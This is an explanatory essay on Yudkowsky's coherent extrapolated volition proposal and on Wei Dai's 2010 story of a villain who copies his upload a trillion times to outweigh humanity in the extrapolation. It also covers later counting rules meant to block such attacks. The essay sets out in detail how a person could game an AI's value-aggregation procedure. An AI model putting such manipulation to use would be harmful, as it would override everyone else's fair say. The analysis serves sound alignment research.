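# Hacking the CEV: could someone steer coherent extrapolated volition by multiplying people?

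## Coherent extrapolated volition in 2004, and whose wishes it counts

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for what a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, ought to do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) suggests that the AI should carry out the wishes humanity would agree on if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Yudkowsky was then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His essay leaves aside the engineering, which he considered the harder problem, and covers only the goal programmers should give the AI if they ever solve it.

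The proposal takes human minds as its input, so the result depends on which minds are included. In June 2010 Wei Dai published a very short story on the discussion forum LessWrong about a villain who copies himself a trillion times before the extrapolation runs and so outweighs everyone else. Whether this could work depends on how the 2004 text combines people's wishes and whom it includes.

### From decisions to volitions

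Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two closed boxes. He decides to take box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. His volition, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, because he would have asked for it had he known where the diamond was. Someone who gave him box A would be following his instructions but not helping him get the diamond.

Yudkowsky calls the procedure that leads from a mind to its volition a "dynamic". In the case of the boxes, the dynamic only has to supply one missing fact. It has far more to do if Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of computers and the question is what he would want an AI's code to look like. He would need years of education, and today's Fred might not recognise the man he became. Yudkowsky calls this gap distance. He also uses two terms that he admitted were ad hoc, spread and muddle. A volition has spread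 when the extrapolation gives no single predictable answer. It has muddle when it contradicts itself, as with a person who would not want a banana if he got one but would complain if he did not get one. Both reduce the weight a wish gets when it is combined with other people's.

The definition of CEV then lists how the dynamic should improve on people as they are. "Knew more" covers the case of the boxes. "Thought faster" also covers thinking better. For example, a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would see a simpler method after another week's thought, and prefer it.

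The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" deals with desires that a person would disown. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others, but his real motive is hatred and he made up the reason afterwards. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his hatred. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.

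The clause "had grown up farther together" means that the extrapolation includes people's contact with one another. Yudkowsky did not want to extrapolate the person each of us would become alone in a padded cell, because contact with others is part of what makes people kinder. Each volition that the dynamic combines therefore depends to some extent on who else is in the extrapolation.

The essay leaves open how closely the process would resemble a vote. Yudkowsky described a detailed model of each individual mind, to which the AI applies upgrades such as new knowledge or another year of reflection. But the target is the population, and an approximation might be enough, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would agree on some proposition. He thought he would enjoy knowing that his own choices had counted, but not in a form that would tempt him to manipulate his extrapolated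 vote. He was considering one person's single vote and did not discuss anyone gaining votes by adding people.

### The coherence rule and its demotion

In the essay, coherence means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, not countered by strong disagreement. It rises as more humans actively agree and falls as more actively disagree, although muddled opposition counts for less. It also rises when people hold their wishes with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. A majority is therefore not enough by itself. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%.

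He gave no formula. If one multiplied the number of people by how strongly they care, each member of the 10% would have to care six times as much as each member of the 60% for the two sides to balance. A different function would give a different ratio, but on any plausible reading the number of people still matters, and a smaller group has to care more strongly to match a larger one.

Yudkowsky also wanted the rule to be cautious, so that coherence would be easier to counter than to create, and the AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to steer humanity into one particular future. If there is an 80% probability that our distant future selves will prize cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive could understand, that may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. Where the extrapolation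 becomes too chaotic, the young AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down in an orderly way, rather than guess.

A few pages later Yudkowsky took much of this back, explaining that he had confused two purposes while writing the essay. One was CEV as an initial dynamic, the first procedure the programmers install, which extrapolated humanity may then rewrite. The other was CEV as a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement under which people might want to spend their time. He now assigned the rules about coherence and influence to the second purpose. They might still appear in the initial dynamic, but only if they did not interfere with rewriting it.

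Yudkowsky worried about inertia. A rule that requires broad compromise before anything changes also applies to changing the rule itself, so if humanity wanted to be rid of compromise, it would have to compromise on how to do it. He thought that avoiding this trap might require letting a sufficiently strong win rewrite the initial dynamic entirely.

This matters for anyone who cites the 60-and-10 example as a protection for minorities. By the end of the same section, Yudkowsky no longer applied the rule to the first round, where a minority would need it most, and he had not settled on a replacement. The change also makes it more important to be included in that round. In *Re: Collective Volition: Wanting vs Doing* (2004), a message to the SL4 mailing list written when the idea was still called "Collective Volition", he stressed that the procedure is based on what extrapolated humankind would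 decide, and that wanting is only a special case of deciding. Those decisions extend to the AI's own code, so whoever belongs to the first electorate helps to write the rules for every later one.

Yudkowsky warned that he might scrap the idea in 2005, but he kept it. His later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, still gives equal weight to all currently existing humans.

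### Who is in the count, and why everyone weighs the same

In the 2004 essay, the extrapolation base (the set of people whose minds serve as the input) is everyone alive, or "humanity's billions as they exist today", about six billion at the time. Yudkowsky used the phrase in a reply to critics who preferred an AI that grants each individual their own wish. He argued that such a design would force the programmers to decide, permanently and on the first attempt, what an individual is and how individuals may affect one another. For instance, a six-month-old infant has no wish to become an adult human, so an AI that extrapolated only what it found in the infant's mind might turn it into something else. He also argued that a collective procedure can later hand power to individuals, while an individual one can't be reversed. He would therefore start from present humanity and let the majority decide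 whether to extend citizenship to chimpanzees in the next round.

That answer leaves open what counts as an individual. It contains almost no counting rule (a rule for which minds count as separate individuals and how much weight each receives) beyond one equal share for each living human. As long as every person has one body and one mind, little more seems necessary. Yudkowsky also leaves "today" undefined. It could mean the day of writing or the day the programmers start the AI, and the population could change a great deal in between. He mentions uploads, which are human minds scanned and run as software, only in passing and does not consider them as voters. He lists universal compulsory uploading among the things that might shock us about the future, and he mentions uploads again in a technical remark on the limits of prediction.

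Yudkowsky gives much more space to why nobody's wishes should count more than anyone else's. He writes that the programmers are "ordinary shmucks" with no claim to a larger vote. An imaginary objector named Dennis thinks it is only fair that he own the world. Yudkowsky replies that he would cross out each adviser's own name before reading the advice, and that a person who cannot put himself in Dennis's place has no reason to recommend listening to Dennis.

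In a longer thought experiment, Yudkowsky imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are skilled enough to build a superintelligence and humble enough to fear their own mistakes. He considers what they would advise an atheist American Jew who was building the same machine. They could not expect him to accept the Qur'an any more than he could expect them to accept his politics, but each side could ask the other to extrapolate beyond its present opinions and to include the whole world. Yudkowsky concludes that he should follow this advice himself.

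The same reasoning rules out giving wise people extra votes. Someone would first have to define wisdom and kindness to weight people by them, and Yudkowsky thought programmers who did so would be taking over the world by proxy. A majority of humanity's extrapolated volitions might later adopt such weights, though he disliked even that option.

Equal weighting was also meant to serve one of the essay's stated aims, which is to avoid giving people alive now a motive to fight over the initial dynamic. A group gains less from seizing the project if everyone's wishes count equally. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, objected in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) that this passage discounts politics. He expected well-funded companies or the US Department of Defense to build the AI first, and thought the government would take over the Singularity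 Institute's project if they did not.

He had a point, and Yudkowsky partly concedes it in the essay. His argument covers only the projects left after excluding anyone who, like Dennis, just wants to rule, and he wrote that he did not know whether even those projects would have anything to fight over. An equal vote may give careful people one less reason to quarrel, but it does not protect against people who are careless or who see a way to exploit the equality itself. The peace-keeping argument is still used. *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, a LessWrong post of April 2026, favours broad representation in something like a CEV process, partly to avoid rewarding whoever races fastest.

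### What a majority could do, and who could stop it

Yudkowsky acknowledged that a majority could use the procedure to harm others. He considered a case in which only 20% of people are kind or would become kind under extrapolation. The other 80% might back a rule that anyone with computing power may do anything with it, including creating innocent sentient beings and torturing them. The rule would pass because it would harm none of the six billion people voting, apart from offending the 20% who care about fairness. The beings it harmed would have no vote because they would not exist yet, and the base would include only people alive today. The 80% might also disenfranchise the 20%, or ensure that they grew up selfish too. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility" under CEV as he then understood it.

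The coherence rule might not have helped even if he had left it in place. In the earlier example, the 10% can resist the 60% because the 60% are muddled and do not much care, but here the 80% form one coherent unit.

Part of Yudkowsky's answer is the hope that extrapolation would dissolve the many disagreements that rest on factual errors or bad reasoning. He also expected hatreds to cancel out, because each side hates the other, and the wishes of people who love everyone, such as Gandhi or Martin Luther King, to add up. Hibbard doubted that the volitions would converge, because any prediction yields a range of possible futures. The essay allows for that outcome, in which case the CEV would do nothing. Hibbard pointed out that this would not prevent other people from building their own AIs. Yudkowsky had little to support his hope, and he described his own impression that most people want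 to be better as "worthless reasoning".

Christian Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's correspondents, was uncomfortable that the design did not exclude the 80/20 outcome. Yudkowsky refused to add a Bill of Rights to it. He argued that the AI could learn of an inalienable right only from people who recognise one, and that programmers who fixed the list in advance would be deciding for everybody else. If he wrote down ten rights himself, he expected to get at least three wrong. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would add such a bill on its own.

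Yudkowsky would accept a veto. The programmers might appoint a Last Judge, chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who looks at the extrapolated outcome before the AI acts on it and returns a single bit, 1 or 0. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He was not certain that the finished theory would call for a Judge, and he saw a danger in having one. An American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have been glad that slavery was gone and still have recoiled from interracial marriage. Similarly, a good future will contain things that appal the person inspecting it, and a nervous Judge could veto it.

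After a refusal, the programmers could try another design, but Yudkowsky allowed them about three attempts in total, because trying many versions until one suited them would be gerrymandering. He equated three attempts to 1.6 bits of influence over the future (the base-2 logarithm of three). One fallback he listed was to extrapolate from a single idealised generic human, which would remove the need to count people.

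## The attack of June 2010, and whether it would work

Wei Dai knew the subject well when he wrote his story. According to the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, he started threads between 2002 and 2008 on SL4, the mailing list where Yudkowsky had defended "Collective Volition", and had posted on LessWrong since 2009.

In the story, set in 2045, Dr. Evil is losing a race against the Singularity Institute to build the first machine intelligence. The Institute's AI is in final testing and will begin extrapolating humanity's volition in a week. Dr. Evil can already scan a brain and run it as software, but his uploads run too slowly to help him catch up. He then realises that he may not need to, because CEV gives all humans equal weight and he assumes that an upload counts as human. If he uploads himself and makes a trillion copies, everyone else combined will have less than 1% of the weight.

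Dr. Evil has storage for only a few hundred uploads, so he turns to compression, since a trillion identical copies of a file can be compressed to little more than the size of one. But CEV might not count identical copies as separate individuals, so he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still have nearly all their information in common, and the archive just fits.

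### The arithmetic

If every mind has the same weight, N copies among M other people hold N/(N + M) of the total weight. With 8 billion other people, a trillion copies would leave them about 0.8%. Eight billion copies would give Dr. Evil half, and about 790 billion would give him 99%. Without compression, he would have only 300 uploads, which would hold about four millionths of one percent.

The compression is more plausible than it sounds. If he has room for exactly 300 uploads, one complete mind can serve as the template, leaving the space of 299 for a trillion sets of differences. Each set can then take up about one three-billionth of a mind. If an upload filled a petabyte (a million gigabytes, a round number for illustration), each copy could differ from the template by about 300 kilobytes. He could manage with much less, since forty bits are enough to number a trillion copies, and each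 could simply remember having seen a different number.

A smaller version of the trick had appeared two years earlier. *The Bedrock of Fairness* (Yudkowsky, 2008) is a dialogue in which three people find a pie in a forest and argue about how to divide it. One of them, Zaire, wants half. A commenter called Dynamically_Linked asked why Zaire doesn't divide himself in two, let each half collect a quarter of the pie, and then merge again. The commenter also suggested that Zaire might bring his dog and claim an equal share for it. In the 2010 thread, someone, possibly Dai, quoted the splitting trick as the work of an "old alter ego".

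### Whether the copies would count

In the copying attack, someone creates many minds that share their values to gain weight in a procedure that counts minds. The attack assumes that uploads count as human, that copies count separately, that a set of values gains weight as more minds hold it, and that the attacker's values survive extrapolation.

Yudkowsky had not said whether uploads would count. Some commenters wanted to exclude them, at least at first. A commenter called anonym objected to any definition of "human" that would leave out an uploaded version of oneself, and asked what would happen to someone who moved their mind into another human body. If that person still counts, it is hard to see why the kind of body should matter. Excluding uploads would stop Dr. Evil but also disenfranchise anyone who had uploaded for ordinary reasons.

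Dai's villain was unsure whether copies count separately. One commenter argued that the minds in the archive are almost entirely potential people, because they would need more computing power before they could diverge from one another. CEV should then give them votes only if it gives votes to potential people in general, and the potential copies of everybody else far outnumber a trillion. This is a good objection to the compressed archive, but a villain with better hardware could run his copies for a year so that each has its own history.

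Douglas_Knight thought the number of people in existence is a matter of fact, though it may not be a whole number. Dre replied that the moral question is how to count people when adding up their interests, and that one vote per person would need a separate justification. Dre seems right, because even with a complete description of the archive, the programmers would still have to decide how much weight to give it.

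### Whether the villain would still be evil

Extrapolation is supposed to change people, so perhaps a trillion extrapolated Dr. Evils would do no harm. One commenter suggested they might even want to reverse the exploit. Baughn replied that the conservative assumption is that Dr. Evil remains evil after enough reflection, perhaps because of brain damage. Vladimir Nesov agreed, and said CEV should presumably leave out such a mind just as it leaves out tigers. Baughn then asked how to decide who is evil, and nobody had a convincing test.

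Nesov was more hopeful about villains with ordinary human minds, but Carl Shulman disagreed. Shulman thought there was a sizeable chance that the desire to rule would persist. He argued that moral philosophy has limited power over the desire for status, even in very intelligent people interested in the subject, and that there is little evidence that thinking faster and knowing more would change this radically. Nesov answered that an extrapolated volition is a wish about what to do with the whole world, which is so unlike anything a person now has in mind that present desires are a poor guide to it. Dai then asked why, in that case, Nesov was confident that even the most evil human's volition would not be that bad.

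Nesov answered that people care to some extent about what others want, and he doubted that even the most twisted human lacks this sympathy entirely. He therefore thought a villain in control would leave a sizeable share of the universe to everyone else's preferences, even if it was orders of magnitude smaller than the villain's own share. Dai mentioned what was then happening in Congo and replied that people also have desires that conflict with sympathy, such as the desire to see their enemies suffer, and that weak sympathy might not override them.

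Dai's reply is hard to answer, because sympathy secures other people a share only if no stronger desire works against them. A commenter called steven0461 had the impression that philosophically competent people tend towards utilitarian rather than egoist values, which would suggest that reflection makes people less selfish. Another, mattnewport, checked the PhilPapers survey of philosophers and found that utilitarians appeared to be a minority, though the survey did not directly compare them with egoists.

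The attack needs only one person who would keep his bad values under extrapolation and has the means to copy himself. Someone who expects his values to survive extrapolation has the most reason to try.

### Whether the copies would agree

If Dr. Evil wants to rule the world, so does each of his copies. The commenter dclayh pointed out that a trillion others' desire not to be ruled by a given copy would cancel that copy's desire to rule. D_Alex concluded that the copies would produce a trillion separate little volitions, which the coherent volition of the remaining 1% would outweigh.

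Whether the attack works depends on what Dr. Evil wants. JoshuaZ noted that it is still dangerous if he wants to destroy the world, or if he wants some Dr. Evil to rule it and doesn't care which. Another commenter, wedrifid, distinguished a man who wants to shape the universe himself from a man who wants the universe to have a certain shape. Copying helps the second man more, because every copy wants the same universe. But copies who each want to rule might still cooperate. They could all prefer dividing the universe among themselves to sharing it with 8 billion strangers, and extrapolation would give them plenty of time to reach such a bargain.

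### Whether the coherence rule protects everyone else

Several commenters thought the requirement that volition be "coherent" already met Dai's objection. One argued that CEV is not a democracy of values, and that a supervillain's goals don't cohere with those of the many humans who reject them. Elithrion replied that the 99% who are Dr. Evil would cohere more with one another than the 1% who are not.

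Mitchell_Porter argued instead that CEV would study how human beings make decisions in general, and would not need to simulate everyone on Earth. The number of minds of each type would then matter much less. However, numbers do count towards coherence in Yudkowsky's essay.

A commenter called blogospheroid reread that essay and found some comfort in its caution, including its demand for more consensus before the AI steers humanity into a narrow slice of the future. He hoped the AI would notice something odd about the trillion copies and ask the programmers to explain. Another commenter, novalis, asked how narrowness would be measured. If it means taking away choices, someone has to decide which choices matter and how to weigh the choices of people not yet born.

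If influence is numbers multiplied by strength of feeling, each of the 8 billion people would have to care 125 times as much as each copy to balance a trillion copies, and 1,250 times as much to balance 10 trillion. Disagreement would also weaken the 8 billion, because they differ about a great deal while the copies all share one man's opinions.

A stricter rule, under which even 0.8% can block the rest, would prevent Dr. Evil from getting the world he wants. But he could also block everyone else, and he would need far fewer copies to do it. About 890 million would make up 10% of the total, the share that can resist 60% in Yudkowsky's example. A deadlock would suit Dr. Evil, who is behind in the race to build an AI, because, as Hibbard had observed, an AI that does nothing leaves other people free to build their own.

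Another LessWrong commenter described the general dilemma. If CEV requires too much consensus, a minority who believe that death is good for people could stop it from making anyone immortal. If it requires too little, 99% of people could agree to kill the other 1%.

The defence is also weak because Yudkowsky had already largely withdrawn the coherence rule from the initial dynamic. He thought a strong win might have to be able to rewrite that dynamic, and agreement among 99% of the minds in the count could be such a win. The Last Judge, if the programmers appointed one, could still refuse the result but not correct the count.

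### Variants without uploads, and one without a villain

One commenter pointed out that Dr. Evil could hack CEV more easily by killing everyone who disagrees with him. This requires no uploads and no theory of what makes copies distinct, because the dead are not part of humanity as it exists when the AI starts. But a movement with 80 million members, 1% of humanity, would have to kill all but about 800,000 of the people outside it to make up 99% of the survivors.

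Another commenter mentioned cultures that encourage high birth rates. Roko thought that differences in reproduction were already changing a population's values, and cited US census projections about minorities. NancyLebovitz replied that those groups would not act as a single bloc. Her objection applies to any attempt to steer CEV through births, since children often reject their parents' values, while copies start with all of the original's values. Births are also a slow method. If a group that makes up 1% of humanity grew by 3% a year while everyone else grew by 1%, it would need about 230 years to make up half of humanity.

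The commenter who raised birth rates also mentioned ideas that happen to be popular when CEV starts. Each person persuaded adds a vote to one side and removes one from the other, so 4 billion converts would shift the margin as much as 8 billion copies. But extrapolation protects much better against persuasion than against copying. MugaSofer discussed a man who hates gay people because he believes that God has told him they are evil. If that belief is false, the man would no longer hold it if he knew more, and the hatred it causes should go too. A campaign built on false claims would therefore win few extrapolated votes, however many people it convinced.

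Indoctrination could still work if it changed what people value for its own sake, because no fact would then refute it. It might also work by changing how people wish to be extrapolated, since the essay, as blogospheroid noted, proposes to follow those wishes. No one in the thread applied this to indoctrination, but a sect could teach its members to want to stay faithful whatever they might learn, and a procedure that followed that wish would preserve the doctrine. Technology that rewired the brain, another possibility raised in the thread, could have the same effect without teaching.

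In the most awkward variant for CEV, a scientist who has never heard of it copies himself into trillions of branches, each examining one hypothesis, and plans to merge or discard them when he has the answer. CEV happens to start while he is still working. The commenter who proposed this case asked whether the AI would give every branch a vote, and pointed out that nobody had tried to defraud the system. Another commenter expected uploads with unrepresentative values to become the majority quickly once the hardware was cheap. Programmers could not deal with either case by detecting and punishing cheats.

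### What Dai wanted the story to show

JoshuaZ doubted that the story deserved its own post, but thought it might have if Dai had proposed a solution. Dai replied that he would understand the complaint if this were just a technical flaw that a simple patch could fix. But he increasingly suspected that preference utilitarianism was seriously wrong. This is the ethical view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences, counted equally. Dai called it the main philosophical underpinning of CEV, and meant the story as further evidence against it.

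A commenter called wuwei objected that CEV is not an ethical theory of this kind, though it might produce preference utilitarianism as its output. Dai agreed that CEV and preference utilitarianism are not identical, but said the attack exploits two principles they share: giving people what they want instead of what you think is good for them, and giving each individual equal weight when people want different things.

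Wuwei is right that extrapolated humanity might reject preference utilitarianism and install something else. But the programmers have to choose whose volitions to extrapolate before there is any output, and Dr. Evil attacks at that point. Shulman's comment is more damaging to Dai's conclusion. He noted that a similar problem arises for hedonic utilitarianism, which aims at pleasure instead of satisfied preferences, and for any procedure that requires counting people. If so, the story is evidence against giving each individual equal weight, but is weak evidence about whether preferences are the right thing to count.

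The blogger Scott Alexander at first accepted the result. He called it a bug in the universe, not in CEV, because once most conscious beings are copies of Dr. Evil, it really is important to give him what he wants. He still thought allowing the copying was bad, since it would make everyone else worse off, and he suggested that the AI could deter it by committing in advance to kill the copies of anyone who tried. Dai asked by whose standard this would increase utility if the copies already held 99% of the weight. Alexander conceded that the AI would commit only to stopping later imitators. On the theory he was defending, the copying is wrong until Dr. Evil has done it, and afterwards almost only his wishes count. Anyone who finds that unacceptable has a reason to doubt the theory, but a committed preference utilitarian may accept it.

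### Building the AI for one person

Several commenters would have avoided the problem by extrapolating one person. AlexMennen argued that a programmer tempted to use humanity's average preferences evidently cares about other people, so an AI that followed the programmer's own preferences would do nearly the same thing. Houshalter agreed that a programmer who wants what is best for humanity will get an AI that pursues it too. He added that the AI would also guard against loopholes like Dr. Evil's, since the programmer doesn't want those either. An anonymous commenter replied to AlexMennen with a parody in which someone claims to be compassionate because he was tempted not to kill some orphans. JoshuaZ said he would prefer a collective decision even if he could impose his own idea of the good, and that many people would probably build the AI together anyway.

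Dai leaned towards using one person's volition. As he understood it, Yudkowsky preferred humanity's volition because it was fair and had a better chance of a good outcome than his own. Dai found neither reason particularly good, though Yudkowsky's persistence made him wonder whether he was missing something. Nesov offered a possible reason by comparing people to flawed calculators, each with its own errors. He thought that examining many of them might show more clearly what correct calculation looks like. This would justify consulting many people without giving each a vote, and a trillion copies of one person would hardly matter because they would all make the same mistakes.

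An AI that extrapolated only one person's volition would be immune to the copying attack. But Dr. Evil turned to copying only because he was losing the race to build his own AI. If the winner's volition alone decides the future, every group has a reason to build its AI first, and Yudkowsky had chosen to weight everyone's volition equally partly to avoid that.

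## Proposed repairs since 2010, and how each could be evaded

Most people who tried to repair CEV wanted to keep extrapolating everyone and change only the counting rule. A new rule has to stop Dr. Evil without taking votes from people who haven't cheated. The programmers also have to choose it before the extrapolation runs, because afterwards Dr. Evil's copies would vote on any correction.

### Restricting the roll

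Counting only people who were alive on some earlier date would exclude the copies. A commenter on Dai's story, *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), considered using the population in about 2000. But that would favour the groups that had multiplied most between 1900 and 2000, and moving the date back to 1900 would favour those that had multiplied before then. The commenter asked why Dr. Evil's copying was any less legitimate than all the earlier population growth.

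Gunnar_Zarncke replied that Dr. Evil multiplied on purpose, and proposed ignoring any change in population that someone caused intentionally, whether by cloning, birth control or murder. Jiro objected that Rome wiped out the Carthaginians, yet nobody proposes adding a couple of million of them to the count. Gunnar_Zarncke then narrowed the rule to changes made in order to gain weight in CEV, which the Romans can't have had in mind. Alexandros suggested fixing the list of people who count as of when the idea of CEV was introduced, since nobody could have manipulated it before then.

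Alexandros's date is less arbitrary than the others, but if the programmers fixed the roll in 2004 and started the AI in 2045, nobody under 40 would have a vote. An attacker could still shorten the roll by killing people on it, because the AI would no longer have their brains to extrapolate from.

Blueberry wanted a stricter test, in which the first round would include only adults who were biological, not duplicated, not mentally ill and "naturally born", and their CEV would decide whom to add. Under questioning from NancyLebovitz, Blueberry also excluded anyone conceived through IVF. The case for being so strict is that wrongly excluding people is easier to correct than wrongly including them. If the first round leaves out some harmless people, the next can admit them, but if it lets in ten trillion fakes, they will outvote anyone who wants to remove them.

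NancyLebovitz thought that building this distinction into something so important would lead to prejudice, and that children might know things about their own needs that adults have forgotten. The people excluded would also have to rely on the voters to dilute their own votes, which the voters may be unwilling to do if most of them are selfish, a possibility Yudkowsky had admitted in 2004.

Another commenter asked why CEV shouldn't count every human who could possibly exist. Making many copies of similar minds would then gain nothing. Dai replied that the AI would need a definition of "human" that separates human minds from other possible minds. It might start from a prototype and count every mind within some distance of it, but whoever picks the prototype then decides the result, and programmers with that power might as well have the AI extrapolate only their own volition. Averaging all existing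 people to get the prototype would make the attack work again, because almost the whole average would come from Dr. Evil's copies.

Someone then suggested finding the most extreme existing humans and counting every possible mind between them. A trillion near-identical copies would hardly move that boundary, but a single mind could move it a long way if it were strange enough. An attacker would therefore edit a few uploads into extremes instead of making many copies. MugaSofer noticed that for every possible mind there is another with the opposite wishes. These wishes would all cancel out unless the definition of "human" already specified what humans want.

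Yudkowsky later argued on Arbital for a simpler boundary, "the people who are still alive". He called it a Schelling boundary, meaning one that stands out enough for people to settle on it without discussion. He argued that if animals or the dead deserve a say, humanity's extrapolated volition can give them one later, whereas a mistake in the base might be permanent. The living can also withdraw their support if the programmers leave them out, while the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". He still included people who can't protest, such as infants and uncontacted tribes, partly because they will live in the future that the AI shapes.

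Yudkowsky also included cryonics patients, whose bodies or brains are in frozen storage, if anyone can retrieve them. This makes Dr. Evil's archive harder to exclude. A compressed upload, like a retrievable patient, is a stored mind that is not running but could run again, and Yudkowsky does not say whether an upload is alive.

He wrote this defence in response to an objection from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who doubted that any boundary stands out strongly. Christiano imagined five people, each with a rival rule:

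- Alice gives equal weight to every living person.
- Bob gives equal weight to every creature the AI can plausibly extrapolate.
- Carol, who is rich, weights people by their current influence.
- Dennis, who is old-fashioned, counts every human who has ever lived.
- Evelyn, who has many children, counts the people who would have existed in future generations.

Christiano added that if the goal is to prevent conflict, the natural rule is to give each person enough influence that they have no reason to defect. Equal weights greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, and these people could obstruct the project.

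Yudkowsky has some support on the narrower question of which group is the obvious one to include. *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic*, a LessWrong post that argues for extrapolating only some people at first, concedes that people would naturally think of all humankind. But Christiano's point about incentives still holds, since the powerful may recognise the obvious boundary and refuse it anyway. Agreement on Alice's rule would not stop the attack either, because Dr. Evil exploits what counts as a "person". Dennis's rule would also fail, because roughly 100 billion people have ever lived and a trillion copies would still hold about 90% of the weight. Carol's rule would do better, since an archive on a disk has no influence, but it rewards anyone who can gain power by other means.

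### Discounting similar minds

Dr. Evil gives each copy a unique experience because he fears that the AI will treat identical copies as one person. A rule that discounts similar minds would make that precaution useless. The physicist Adrian Kent provides an argument for such a rule, though he was writing about the value of lives, not about votes.

In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines that Alice and several others are terminally ill at 21. Programmers can scan their intact brains and let them live on as software, sealed off from the rest of the world. They can run Alice's life N times, or run N different people once each. If each life has value V, either choice is worth NV, and copying Alice is cheaper because it takes only one scan. Yet Kent finds it hard to escape the intuition that a billion identical Alices are worth less than a billion different people, a view he calls replication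 inferiority. On the stronger view, replication futility, the repeats add no value.

Kent then adds small glitches, such as a pixel in Alice's visual field that is briefly a slightly different shade. It would be strange if such a glitch restored the full value of a repeated life, so he concludes that near-identical lives are together worth little more than identical ones. The same reasoning would apply to copies that differ by one experience. But it rests on intuition, and someone who thinks a second Alice's pain matters as much as the first's may reject it.

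To apply the idea, an AI would need a distance d(L, L′) between any two lives, and a function V(L₁, …, L_N) that uses those distances to value N lives together. For votes, the simplest version would give each mind a weight of one divided by the number of minds within some distance ε of it, including itself. A trillion copies within ε of one another would then share one vote.

The same rule might give identical twins half a vote each. JoshuaZ asked in the 2010 thread whether twins raised together should get less weight than two unrelated people. Baughn thought they should, but was unsure about two nearly identical strangers on opposite sides of the world. PhilGoetz warned that weighting people by how much they differ would give insane people a lot of weight and homogeneous cultures very little, so that the basic precepts of Judaism, Christianity and Islam might each count as one person. Tiiba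 compared it to an election with one vote per party, in which believers in Time Cube, an eccentric internet theory about the nature of days, would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats.

Kent saw that a similarity measure might devalue existing people who resemble one another. He proposes treating the distance between any two people now alive as effectively infinite, and hopes someone can find axioms to justify this. But the discount would then apply only to new minds, which makes it another kind of cut-off date.

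The programmers could instead make ε small enough for twins to keep two votes. Dr. Evil would then make each copy as different from the others as one twin is from another, changing its memories and tastes but not its politics. This would at least require more storage. If each copy had to differ from the template by 1% of a mind, his space for 300 uploads would hold about 30,000 copies, and a trillion copies would take as much space as 10 billion complete uploads. The discount would stop Dr. Evil with the hardware he has in the story, but it would not stop someone with enough hardware.

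Blueberry tried looking only at what minds want, to avoid measuring whole minds. If Dr. Evil's wish to destroy the world counts as 1, the same wish would count as 1/10 in his first copy, 1/100 in the next, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + … never exceeds 10/9, however many copies he makes.

This rule would be disastrous if it applied to everyone. If billions of people wanted to live and three wanted to kill them all, the billions would have a weight of about 1.111 and the three would have 1.11. The rule could apply only to copies, but then the AI would again have to decide who is a copy. Blueberry also suggested treating minds with the same utility function (a complete ranking of what they want) as one entity, and thought Dr. Evil could evade this only by giving his copies different aims, so that they would no longer all want something evil. But the copies could all want him to rule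 and differ only on something trivial, such as where to put his statue.

Blueberry also considered counting distinct hours of experience. Someone who has lived 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, would count as one person, and a copy with one hour of its own would add 1/300,000 of a person. Blueberry rejected the idea because ten trillion copies with one new hour each "should do it", but they would add up to only about 33 million people, less than half a percent of the 7 billion then alive. Matching all 7 billion would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ copies.

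The rule is therefore stronger than Blueberry thought. Unless Dr. Evil can write false memories straight into the archive, compression would not help him much, because someone has to live through each new hour. His 300 uploads, running at human speed, would need about 800 million years to live enough hours, but ten trillion copies that really ran could do it in nine days. The rule would also give an 80-year-old eight times the weight of a ten-year-old.

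Another proposal in the thread was to weight people by how much computing their minds will do in future. An archive that never runs would then count for nothing, but the commenter who proposed the rule admitted that people who could afford more computing power would have more votes. The rule also looks circular, because CEV would help decide who gets the computers.

### Dividing one vote among a person's copies

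A fixed discount on each copy is not enough, since an attacker can make up for it with more copies. In *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2023) imagines such a discount for AI systems that might or might not be persons. He warns that giving a system with a 15% chance of being a person 15% of a vote "could still wreak havoc". At that rate, a trillion systems would have 150 billion votes, about 95% of the total if 8 billion humans had one each.

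A rule that keeps the total number of votes constant avoids this. A commenter proposed one in *Ideas wanted*, a 2013 LessWrong thread about democracy in a world of uploads, started on behalf of researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. Everyone who has a vote today would keep it, and anyone who made a copy would split their vote with the copy. If copies begin with their original's opinions, the political balance would shift only when someone changed their mind.

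Others in the thread preferred to make new copies wait to vote, much as children wait 18 years. That would stop people from multiplying just before an election and merging after it. But an upload could design its copies not to diverge, so they would still agree with it after the wait. An attacker targeting CEV would only have to start earlier.

In *3. Uploading* (2023), part of a LessWrong series on AI and ethics, Roger Dearnaley takes up the idea of dividing the vote. He would give one vote to each original biological individual. If someone's brain does not survive the scan, the upload inherits the vote. If the original survives, or the upload makes copies, they all share one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth, under rules he leaves open. He thinks uploads must have rights because they would want what humans want and would resent being second-class citizens.

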